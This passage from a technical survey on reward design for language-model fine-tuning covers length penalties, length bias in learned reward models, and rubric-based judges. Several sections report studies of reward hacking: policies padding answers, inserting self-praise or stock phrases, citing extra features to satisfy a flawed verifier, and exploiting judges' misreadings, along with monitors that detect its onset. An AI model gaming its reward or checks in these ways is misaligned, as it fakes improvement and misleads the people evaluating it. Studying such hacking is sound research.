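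Penalties for short text can end up favouring empty text. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, on a model that transcribes document pages, describes a direct penalty for long outputs but none for short ones, because penalising brevity could make it more profitable for the model to write nothing than to transcribe half the page. The cap that Wang and colleagues use on their length penalty suggests one way this could happen. With their Reddit settings, every message below about 36% of the reference length receives the same penalty of 0.25, even an empty one, and an empty message contains nothing for another penalty to apply to. The length penalty also stops growing at about 2.9 times the reference length, so beyond that point it no longer discourages the policy from writing more.

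A model trained only on a length reward mostly learns to match the target length. *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026) trained one version of its model on the length score alone. That version and the one trained on the full mixture kept closest to the target length, while the versions trained on a single content score did best on the content that score measured.

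The case for a length reward is clearest with recall, which cannot fall when a policy adds words. Suppose the policy copies the whole Harwick news item instead of summarising it. The item has 44 words and contains every word of the reference except "after", so the copy's ROUGE-1 recall is 19/20 = 0.95, compared with 0.50 for the paraphrase. Precision drops to 19/44 = 0.43, but F is still 0.59, above the paraphrase's 0.54. A 30-word limit would rule this copy out.

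### How much of human-feedback training was length

Learned reward models can also favour long text, although nobody designs them to. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a policy trains against a reward model trained on pairs of better and worse answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of such pairs. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, labelled by humans. Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote both the better and the worse reply.

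To separate length from other improvements, they sorted outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bucket. Then they repeated the training with a reward that ignored content altogether:

reward = 1 − |n/L − 1|

Here n is the output length and L is the target length, which ranges from 120 to 250 tokens depending on the data set. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared the results with the starting model's answers.

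| Data set | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer outputs. The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets.

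Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the length-trained policy. They suspect that the KL penalty led the trained policy to reach the target length with more descriptive text, because repetitive filler would have moved it far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

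The reward models seem to have learned length because it was the easiest pattern in the data. The WebGPT reward model picked the answer that people preferred in 61.5% of pairs, while always picking the longer answer would have done so in 55.7%. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward didn't solve the problem, because training then failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets.

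These results come from small models and 2023 reward models, and the simulated annotators may themselves have favoured length. The runs were also short, which turned out to affect the results.

### Rebuilding a learned reward from simple parts

Kim and Seo asked which simple features would reproduce the effect of a strong reward model, an approach they called "reverse reward engineering". They trained policies on readable formulas and used a reward model with 34 billion parameters as the held-out measure. An attempt succeeded if the held-out score kept rising along with the formula's score.

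They began with the length bonus and multiplied it by further terms. The first, variety, is the number of distinct three-word sequences divided by the number of all three-word sequences, so it falls when text repeats itself. The second, relevance, is the similarity between the vectors of the prompt and the answer. The final version used different formulas for two kinds of prompt:

open-ended prompts: length × variety × relevance to the prompt

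prompts with a definite answer: variety × relevance to a reference answer

Multiplying length and variety worked better than adding them. One likely reason is that very low variety cancels the gain from length in a product, while a long enough text could make up for low variety in a sum.

The next table shows the results for one of the two data sets. The rank correlation is 1 if the formula's score and the held-out score always rise together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

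| Reward | Rank correlation with held-out score | Average tokens | Repetition of four-word sequences | Relevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | not applicable | 126 | 0.05 | 85.9% |
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 0.32 | 76.5% |
| Length × variety | 0.05 | 285 | 0.17 | 81.6% |
| Length × variety × relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 0.13 | 84.8% |
| Final version | 0.99 | 243 | 0.09 | 85.1% |

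When length was the only reward, the held-out score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps and then fell steadily, while the length score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with learned proxies. The timing of the decline also explains the apparent conflict with Singhal and colleagues, whose runs lasted at most 400 steps and so probably ended before it began.

The damage also extended to tasks outside the training data. When a model was trained on length alone, its ROUGE-L on a collection of standard language tasks fell from 34.9 to 7.4. The final version kept it at 34.9. Training directly on the large reward model, whose score was used as a proxy for quality, lowered ROUGE-L to 17.3, a decline that the score did not reflect.

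The rebuilt formula matched the large reward model much more closely in its effect on training than in its judgements. On a benchmark of preference pairs, the formula chose the better answer 59.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for the large model. Relevance without length did not raise the held-out score either, so length seems to have been necessary, but to have helped only in combination with terms that stopped padding from raising the reward.

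### What happens without the brake

In *Sphinx* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to review proposed changes to software. For each change, a language model wrote a checklist of points that a good review should raise, and the reward depended on how many of them the review covered. Longer reviews have more chances to cover a point, so the team multiplied the reward by a length factor. This factor is 1 while the review stays within a set multiple of the reference length, then falls along a curve to a fixed minimum. They also trained a version of the 7-billion-parameter model without the length factor.

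| Training | Checklist coverage | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length factor | 25.73 | 11.52 | 13.15 |
| Without length factor | 25.35 | 3.25 | 4.86 |

Checklist coverage on the test set hardly changed and did not improve, while both overlap scores fell by more than 60%. BLEU-1 measures precision, so if the reviews still contained as many matching words as before, they must have been about three and a half times as long. Zhang and colleagues regard BLEU and ROUGE as poor measures of a review's quality, but here these scores reflected a change that checklist coverage did not.

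Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *SERL*, where a model judges its own outputs. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and compares them in pairs, and each answer's reward depends on how often it wins. Because such judges tend to favour longer answers, the team counts a comparison only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's. It then multiplies each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 110-token answer that beats a 100-token one earns 0.91 of a win, while a 90-token winner would earn 1.11.

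Without this rule, the model's summaries of news articles grew to an average of more than 1,000 tokens within a few iterations of training, while with it the average stayed around 600. This comparison shows that the rule controls length, but it doesn't show how much the rule improves the summaries.

In the same study, a policy trained on ROUGE-L had the opposite problem. Its summaries were about a fifth as long as those from Ou and colleagues' method, and GPT-4o preferred the longer summaries in 99% of comparisons. Ou and colleagues suggest poor reference summaries or reward hacking as the cause. GPT-4o's preference for longer text may have widened the margin, but a reward component that keeps text close to a short reference can clearly make it too short for the judge.

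Both *Sphinx* and *SERL* trained without a KL penalty, which may have let length grow faster. Restoring the penalty might slow that growth, but in *Sphinx* it lowered checklist coverage to 22.86.

### Taking length out of the reward model

A separate penalty leaves the reward model's preference for length in place and tries to offset it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, removed the preference from the reward model instead. They gave the model two output layers, or heads, which read the same internal representation. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training pushes the sum r_Q + r_L to be higher for the answer that people preferred, and adds this term to the loss:

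|corr(r_Q, n)| − corr(r_L, n)

Here corr is the correlation across a batch of answers, and n is again the number of tokens. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. The length head can then account for the preferences that length explains, and the quality head has to account for the rest. Before reinforcement learning begins, the developers discard the length head and use only r_Q as the reward.

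Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal answer length, so that a judge's preference for long text could not determine the result. Subtracting a simple length penalty from the reward, r − α·n, worked better than using the ordinary reward model alone, and *ODIN* worked better still. They ran fewer experiments with the length penalty, so the size of the difference between it and *ODIN* is uncertain. A larger KL penalty also limited the growth in length, but it kept the policy close to the starting model, and the policy won less often.

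The quality head's output can still depend on length even if the two have zero correlation in a batch. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) therefore changed length and content separately in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. One rewrite kept the meaning and changed the length, and the other kept the length roughly constant and changed the content.

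Shortening an answer without changing its content tests a reward model for length bias. If the model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, but scores B above the shortened A, then the original ranking was due to length. By this test, 47% of the pairs showed length bias. The team then retrained the model to score B above the shortened A, and to score original answers above versions of the same length with worse content.

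After an adjustment for length, a policy trained with the corrected reward model beat a fixed opponent in 37.2% of comparisons, against 19.0% with the uncorrected one. Its answers were about half as long. Even without the adjustment, the win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. The team also reran *ODIN* on their own 3-billion-parameter base model, where it reached only 12.2% with answers of similar length, so brevity alone can't explain the improvement.

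The reward model's accuracy makes the result harder to interpret. On pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the uncorrected model matched their preference 25% of the time and the corrected one 49%. The correction removed a strong bias but left the model no better than chance on these pairs. Kim and colleagues do not show which of the reward model's remaining abilities made the policy so much better.

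### Whether a length correction removes useful detail

Suppose the policy adds a sentence to the Harwick paraphrase: "Buses will use the Station Road crossing until it reopens." The summary grows from 17 words to 27, and the band penalty rises from 0 to 0.03. Ten words of filler would raise the penalty by the same amount. Because a length penalty cannot distinguish the two, the policy will keep the useful sentence only if another component rewards it by more than the penalty subtracts.

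Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested whether corrections to the reward model have a similar cost. They argue that the right length depends on the question, since someone who asks for a simple explanation of a topic often wants more text than someone who asks for one fact. Their own reward model has a quality head and a length head, as in *ODIN*, but keeps both. A third head reads only the prompt x and decides how much length should count:

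reward = quality(x, y) + p(x) · length(x, y)

They split WebGPT pairs into those where length affected people's preferences and those where it did not. In the table, "balanced data" means training on pairs in which the longer answer is no more likely to be preferred than the shorter one.

| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Errors where length matters | Errors where it does not | Average answer length after training |
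|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

The two uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on prompts where length mattered and lowered overall accuracy. The trained policies followed the same pattern. Where length mattered, the *ODIN* policy won 26% of comparisons against the uncorrected policy and lost 40%, as judged by GPT-4o. On the other prompts, it won 30% and lost 22%. The adaptive version won more often than it lost on both groups, by 40% to 30% where length mattered and 34% to 26% on the other prompts.

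So the objection has some force against corrections that treat every prompt alike. The test probably makes it look stronger than it is, because Bu and colleagues formed the groups by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. A reward model that favours long text will do well on the group where the preferred answer is longer and badly on the other. GPT-4o's bias towards length would also put *ODIN*'s shorter answers at a disadvantage. The adaptive model's overall accuracy is only one percentage point higher than the uncorrected model's.

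Earlier results also suggest that the effect of rewarding length depends on the task. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data by length, the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's 203, and still beat those from ordinary training in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, balancing shortened the answers only from 94 tokens to 82, and they won 44% of comparisons. Kim and Seo found that leaving out the length bonus helped for questions with a definite answer. On the standard language tasks, their final version scored 34.9, compared with 22.6 for the version that rewarded length on every prompt.

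## The learned principle reward

The self-praising Harwick summary does well on ROUGE, BERTScore and the length score, although it gets the duration of the closure wrong. The judge model behind a principle reward reads the news item as well as the summary, so it can in theory catch the error. But the judge is a trained model too, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes, as well as anything the principles don't cover.

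### From a rubric to a number

Some scorers take one principle and give a mark on a scale, for instance from 1 to 10. Others work through a rubric and decide for each criterion whether it holds. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used the second format, with separate weighted criteria for each prompt in place of one overall mark. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add up the judge's decisions like this:

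R = (Σ w·g over criteria with w > 0 + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over criteria with w < 0) / Σ |w|

Here g is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with a negative weight describe faults, and an output earns their points by avoiding those faults. The next table applies an invented rubric to the Harwick summaries, with the weights in brackets.

| Output | Reports the closure (3) | Gives five months (3) | Mentions the cracks (2) | Makes a false statement (−2) | Score |
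|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.0 |
| Keyword string | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.0 |
| Padded summary | yes | yes | no | no | 0.8 |
| Self-praising summary | yes | no | no | yes | 0.3 |

This rubric puts the self-praising summary last, as it should, but it also gives the keyword string full marks because none of the four criteria mentions grammar. The judge applied the rubric correctly, so a better judge would not help.

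The judge can also misapply a criterion. If it accepted the sentence "This summary is accurate, neutral and complete" as true and found no false statement, the self-praising summary would score 0.5. A better judge would fix that error, but a longer rubric might not.

### Where the principles come from

People can write the principles by hand. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) curated 200 principles covering content, logic, structure, style and tone, including one that favours clear, concise language without jargon. They trained a scorer on 150 and kept the other 50 to test whether it could apply principles that were not in its training data. Principles generally worked best when written as structured rules with ranked goals.

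A second source is existing human feedback on model answers, which *RLBFF* (2025) turns into yes-or-no principles. Its data contain about 33,000 principles, but only 1,414 are distinct, so each occurs about 23 times on average. The project also built PrincipleBench to test scorers, using human labels such as "contains repetitions" and "key information is missing". It kept a label only if all three annotators agreed, which removes mistakes but also the contested cases that a scorer would find hardest.

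The scorer from this work, NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025), takes a prompt, an answer and a principle chosen by the user, and returns a number. In September 2025 it scored 81.4% on JudgeBench and 86.2% on RM-Bench, two tests of whether a scorer picks the better answer. Both tests mostly measure correctness, so they provide little evidence of how well it judges principles such as clarity or tone.

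Finally, a model can write the principles itself, which costs little and lets them fit each prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this at the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They had two models pick the best answer without principles, with principles the model had written itself, and with filtered principles from GPT-4o. The team kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led to the correct verdict. The table shows how often each model was right on two sets of test questions.

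| Judge and principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 76.1% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, self-generated | 75.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4o, filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B, none | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B, self-generated | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B, filtered | 68.0% | 57.3% |

Self-generated principles made almost no difference, except for the weaker model on Chat Hard. Filtered principles helped every time, though usually by less than two points. The filter needed the correct verdicts, which nobody has for new outputs during training. The result therefore shows how much good principles could help, but not how to find them without those verdicts.

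### Training the scorer

Liu and colleagues responded by training a model to write better principles. Their scorer reads the prompt and the answers, writes principles, uses them to criticise each answer, and marks each answer from 1 to 10. They trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if the answer known to be best got the highest mark and −1 otherwise. This reward does not measure the principles directly, so training improves them only to the extent that they change which answer gets the highest mark.

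The trained 27-billion-parameter model averaged 69.9% across four benchmarks, and 67.5% without the principle-writing step. Its scores vary between runs because each run produces different principles. The team took advantage of this variation by running the model several times and summing the scores. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 67.9% for one run to 71.0% for the sum of 32. It reached 72.8% when the team summed only the 16 runs that a second model picked as most reliable. Summed scores are also finer-grained, so fewer outputs tie, and under GRPO the policy learns nothing from a group of tied outputs.

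Yu and colleagues gave their scorer the principle as an input. To make training data, they had ten language models answer each prompt while trying to follow a principle. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acted as judges and scored and ranked the answers. A program then kept the longest ranking in which at least three of the four judges agreed on the order of every pair. This gave about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

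The scorer was then trained with GRPO on its own mixed reward, weighted 0.85 for accuracy and 0.15 for format. The accuracy part penalised a wrong order more heavily when the two answers were further apart in quality. On the 50 unseen principles, the scorer ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the model it started from and 67.4% for a version that was never given the principles, so the scorer seems to use the principle it receives.

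People checked the test rankings but not the training labels, so the scorer may have learned any bias the four judges share. GPT-4.1 ordered 82.5% of the test pairs correctly, but it had helped produce the answer key.

Yu and colleagues also used the scorer as the only reward for a chat model with 8 billion parameters. One written principle asked the model to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives, and not refuse safe requests. After training on 2,000 prompts, the model refused slightly fewer safe requests and gave more constructive refusals to unsafe ones. GPT-4.1 also preferred its general answers to those of the starting model. These results are good evidence that a written principle can steer a policy, but weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because the comparison covers only finished models and GPT-4.1 had helped to label the scorer's training data.

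The benchmark figures have a similar limit. Liu and colleagues left reinforcement learning against their scorer to future work, so they measured its accuracy on answers that had not been optimised for its score.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues measured what happens to rubric scores once a policy trains on them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and an otherwise identical run used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

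As a held-out measure, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers using the same rubrics and formula. Any gap between the two scores therefore came from how the judges interpreted the criteria.

To track hacking over time, the team defined the *exploitation rate*:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

N is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion that it did not credit at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. If a Harwick summary newly earns credit for the closure, the five months and the cracks, and the panel unanimously rejects only the cracks, the rate is 2/8, or 25%.

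The agreement and false-credit figures below come from the starting model's answers, before any training.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel | False credits | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39% → 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no trend |

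With the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. By the end, the panel rejected about two thirds to three quarters of the new credits. In medicine, a policy with 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise as the one with 7 billion, consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies did not over-optimise more.

The exploitation rate covers only new credits, so it can rise simply because real improvements run out while the judge's random errors continue. The high starting values probably reflect such errors too, since the policy had barely begun to learn.

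The panel's own scores show a more moderate effect. In the medical run with the weak judge, they rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the same model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy, though on HealthBench later training undid about a fifth of the gain.

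The judges agreed with human experts at surprisingly similar rates. On a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 against the medical experts' decisions and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, while the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were only about four points apart on ordinary answers, but training with them had very different outcomes, so a test on ordinary answers may be a poor guide to how well a judge withstands optimisation.

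### What the judges misread

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 false credits and sorted the explanations into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge accepted some of them. A summary that mentions the closure would get credit for "mentions the closure and its cause".
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it, or accepted a claim without the reason that the criterion required.
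- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the exact point.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the same borderline answers over time, without finding new ways to exploit the judges. Splitting compound criteria into single ones might remove some errors in the first group, though the team did not test this.

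They also looked for a warning sign that needs no panel. At each checkpoint they put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and computed

gap = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)] per token

The gap is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like what it would write with the rubric. In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, both stopped improving around the middle of training, but the training reward did not show this.

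In the same check, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could read the medical rubric. Without the rubric, reinforcement learning with the weak judge never raised the policy's score above 0.38.

### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has found. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, released a test bed called CHERRL that plants one known bias in the judge:

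biased reward = clean reward + α·b

The clean reward was a rubric score from an ordinary judge. A second judge set b to 1 if the output had the planted feature and to 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. The planted feature was a specific word or phrase, a blessing or similar friendly phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a rigid format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each of these biases on two data sets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine.

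Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The team dated its onset to the step at which the biased reward had clearly diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common in high-scoring outputs. The table gives these steps and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature occurred more often in good answers than in bad ones.

| Data set | Planted bias | Onset of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
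|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly phrase | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each data set, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature involved was already more common in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with the good answers. Self-praise was more common in bad answers and took more than 450 steps to spread. These results come from only six runs, but the policy found the biases in the same order when the team set α to 0.3 or 1.0.

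The two runs without hacking were friendly phrases on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench. Both features were probably rare in those answers, and GRPO cannot reinforce something the policy never samples. Ability also mattered, as the format spread slowly after its onset and Qwen3-4B could produce it in only 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

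The damage varied a lot. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, and clean training raised this to 47.4. The policy trained with the bias towards specific words scored 44.4, and the one trained with the friendly phrase scored 43.2. Both lost most of this gain but did no worse than the starting model. Self-praise lowered the score to 36.1.

Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a judge model to compare answers, misleadingly scored the self-praising VerInstruct policy above the cleanly trained one, at 10.5 to 8.5. On a stricter test of instruction following, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 and the cleanly trained one 33.3. The team suspects that the Arena-Hard judge is also biased towards self-praise, and a held-out measure is of little use if it shares the training judge's bias.

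### Detecting the onset from training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues then built an agent that searches a training log for the onset of hacking. It has access to the step, prompt, output, overall score and rubric, but not the clean reward. It compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a shortcut that the policy might be using, counts how often that shortcut occurs, and narrows down the step at which the policy started using it.

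Across the six hacked runs, the best version was off from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 198 to 420. A simpler monitor that judged each checkpoint separately raised no alarm in three of the six runs, probably because a stock phrase looks harmless until someone notices that it has spread to every answer.

All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the comparison cannot measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent's tools also include checks for known kinds of shortcut. Each run had only one planted bias, and finding several real biases at once would be harder.

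### Measuring hacking output by output

Both studies still rely on language models as the held-out measure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this by using a task with computable answers. Access rules determine whether a request is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool involved. A 4-billion-parameter model must give the decision and name the features that explain it.

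There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all to find the smallest sets of features that determine the decision regardless of the other features. The exact reward combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to such a set, and recall is the largest share of any one such set that the explanation covers.

The team trained the model for 150 steps on the exact reward and on several flawed versions of it, while the exact checker scored every output. The table shows results from the first run of each version, tested on rules the model had not seen.

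| Reward in training | True score | Features cited, start → end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.731 | not applicable |
| Exact | 0.838 | 5.3 → 3.9 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| 15% random errors | 0.678 | 5.8 → 4.3 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 |

The sufficiency reward checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Adding features can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the policy learned to cite more of them. One late output cited eight features when three decided the case. On the test episodes, this reward finished at 0.940 while the true score was 0.667. The recall-only reward failed in the same way. ROUGE recall has a similar flaw, since it rewards copying the whole article.

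The other flawed rewards did not produce this padding. When only the decision was rewarded, every output in a group soon had the right decision, so all the advantages were zero and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Random errors weakened the learning signal. Some flaws did little harm because they barely changed the order of the outputs, which is what GRPO mainly depends on.

Before training, the team had measured each reward's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They fitted the eventual loss of true score, compared with training on the exact reward, as

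loss ≈ β · (selection error) · (share of steps with a learning signal)

The constant β was 1.81 for rewards that tend to overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that tend to underrate them. Overrating does more harm because it rewards bad behaviour that the policy can then repeat, while underrating mostly leaves good examples unrewarded. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini tended to overrate. On science questions, it wrongly marked 19.8% of criteria as met and only 4.4% as unmet.

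The constants did not hold in ten further runs on different software and hardware. The sufficiency reward did some harm in every run, but only between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. Selection error can therefore indicate that a reward is likely to do harm, but not how large the loss will be.

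The language-model judge, a version of Claude Haiku, did about as well as the exact reward. This result is encouraging but narrow, because the judge only had to recognise which features an explanation cited, which is easier than deciding whether a summary is neutral. The run was also short. In CHERRL, three of the six planted biases took hold only after step 300, although steps in the two studies are not directly comparable.

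### Principle drift

A judge that writes its own principles can also fail if it reads the answer first. According to *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* (ICML 2026), such a judge tends to adjust its criteria to suit the answer, which the paper calls *principle drift*. After reading the padded Harwick summary, for instance, a judge might decide that a good summary should stress how important the decision is. The policy then learns to write showy or evasive answers that bring out favourable criteria.

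The remedy is to write the criteria first, as a teacher might before reading any essays. The resulting scorer, IP-GRM, works in two stages, where Q is the prompt, A the answer, P the principles and r the mark:

1. Draw P from p(P | Q), with only the prompt in view.
2. Draw the judgement and r from p(judgement, r | Q, P, A).

For a given prompt, the principles then carry no information about the answer. IP-GRM also writes them once per prompt and reuses them for every output in a GRPO group. This saves computation and makes the advantages more meaningful, because comparing marks within a group makes little sense if the judge used a different standard for each output.

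According to *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, models trained this way were more stable, were harder to fool, and wrote better answers in creative writing, safety and reasoning tasks. Many judges still write their principles after seeing the answers. DeepSeek's scorer does this, though it can apply one set of principles to all the answers. With the November judge prompt in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the judge also sees both answers before writing a rubric, and labels which answer each criterion favours.

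There is a reasonable case for letting the judge read the answers before it writes its principles. Liu and colleagues argue that the principles can then adapt to those answers. A judge that has seen an unusual fault can write a criterion against it, whereas a judge working from the prompt alone has to anticipate every fault.

One compromise is to change the criteria between rounds of training, without adjusting them to each answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, also from ICML 2026, does this and has the model compare pairs of its own outputs. The model's creative writing kept improving past 1,000 steps, while models trained with the comparison methods levelled off or collapsed within a few hundred. Because the method also changes how outputs are marked, this result does not isolate the benefit of changing the criteria.

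### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse text. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained on the strong judge. Using the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so a weak judge cannot explain the reversal.

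The panel's average marks without the rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

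Longer answers also contained more false claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to make more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The number of false claims apparently rose because the policy made more claims overall. The rubrics deducted few points for the false ones.

The judges without rubrics still had general criteria: completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. Their instructions emphasised factual correctness and added that a long list with several errors should score below a short accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares detailed rubrics with a short general one that includes brevity as a criterion. No people rated the overall quality of the answers, and each setting had only one training run.

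The same policy did less badly on HealthBench prompts. Its answers grew only to about 3,400 characters, and its overall mark fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Among cases where the panel's majority had a clear preference both with and without the rubrics, the majority chose the starting model 57% of the time when judging without rubrics, much closer to an even split.

A stronger judge still reduced the decline in the overall mark. By the end of the medical runs, the mark had fallen by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Applying the criteria more accurately removed more than half of the loss in both subjects, and the rest probably came from what the rubrics left out.

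Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong, which complicates the obvious fix of adding more penalties. They suggest testing rubrics that put more weight on faults, but had not yet done so. In a mixed reward, a length penalty could partly make up for the missing penalties by lowering the reward when the medical answers nearly triple in length.

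## How the weighted sum decides which reward is exploited

A length penalty can restrain a policy that accumulates rubric points only if the penalty has enough influence on the update. Under GRPO, a reward component's influence depends on the weight the designer gives it, how widely its scores vary among outputs for the same prompt, and whether those scores correlate with the other components' scores.

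### Four outputs, scored two ways

The table shows invented scores for four outputs to the same prompt. All weights are 1, and the length component is a yes-or-no test. The last column gives GRPO's advantage for the sum.

| Output | ROUGE | BERTScore | Length | Principle | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.78 | +1.07 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.08 | −0.80 |
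| C | 0.35 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.72 | +0.91 |
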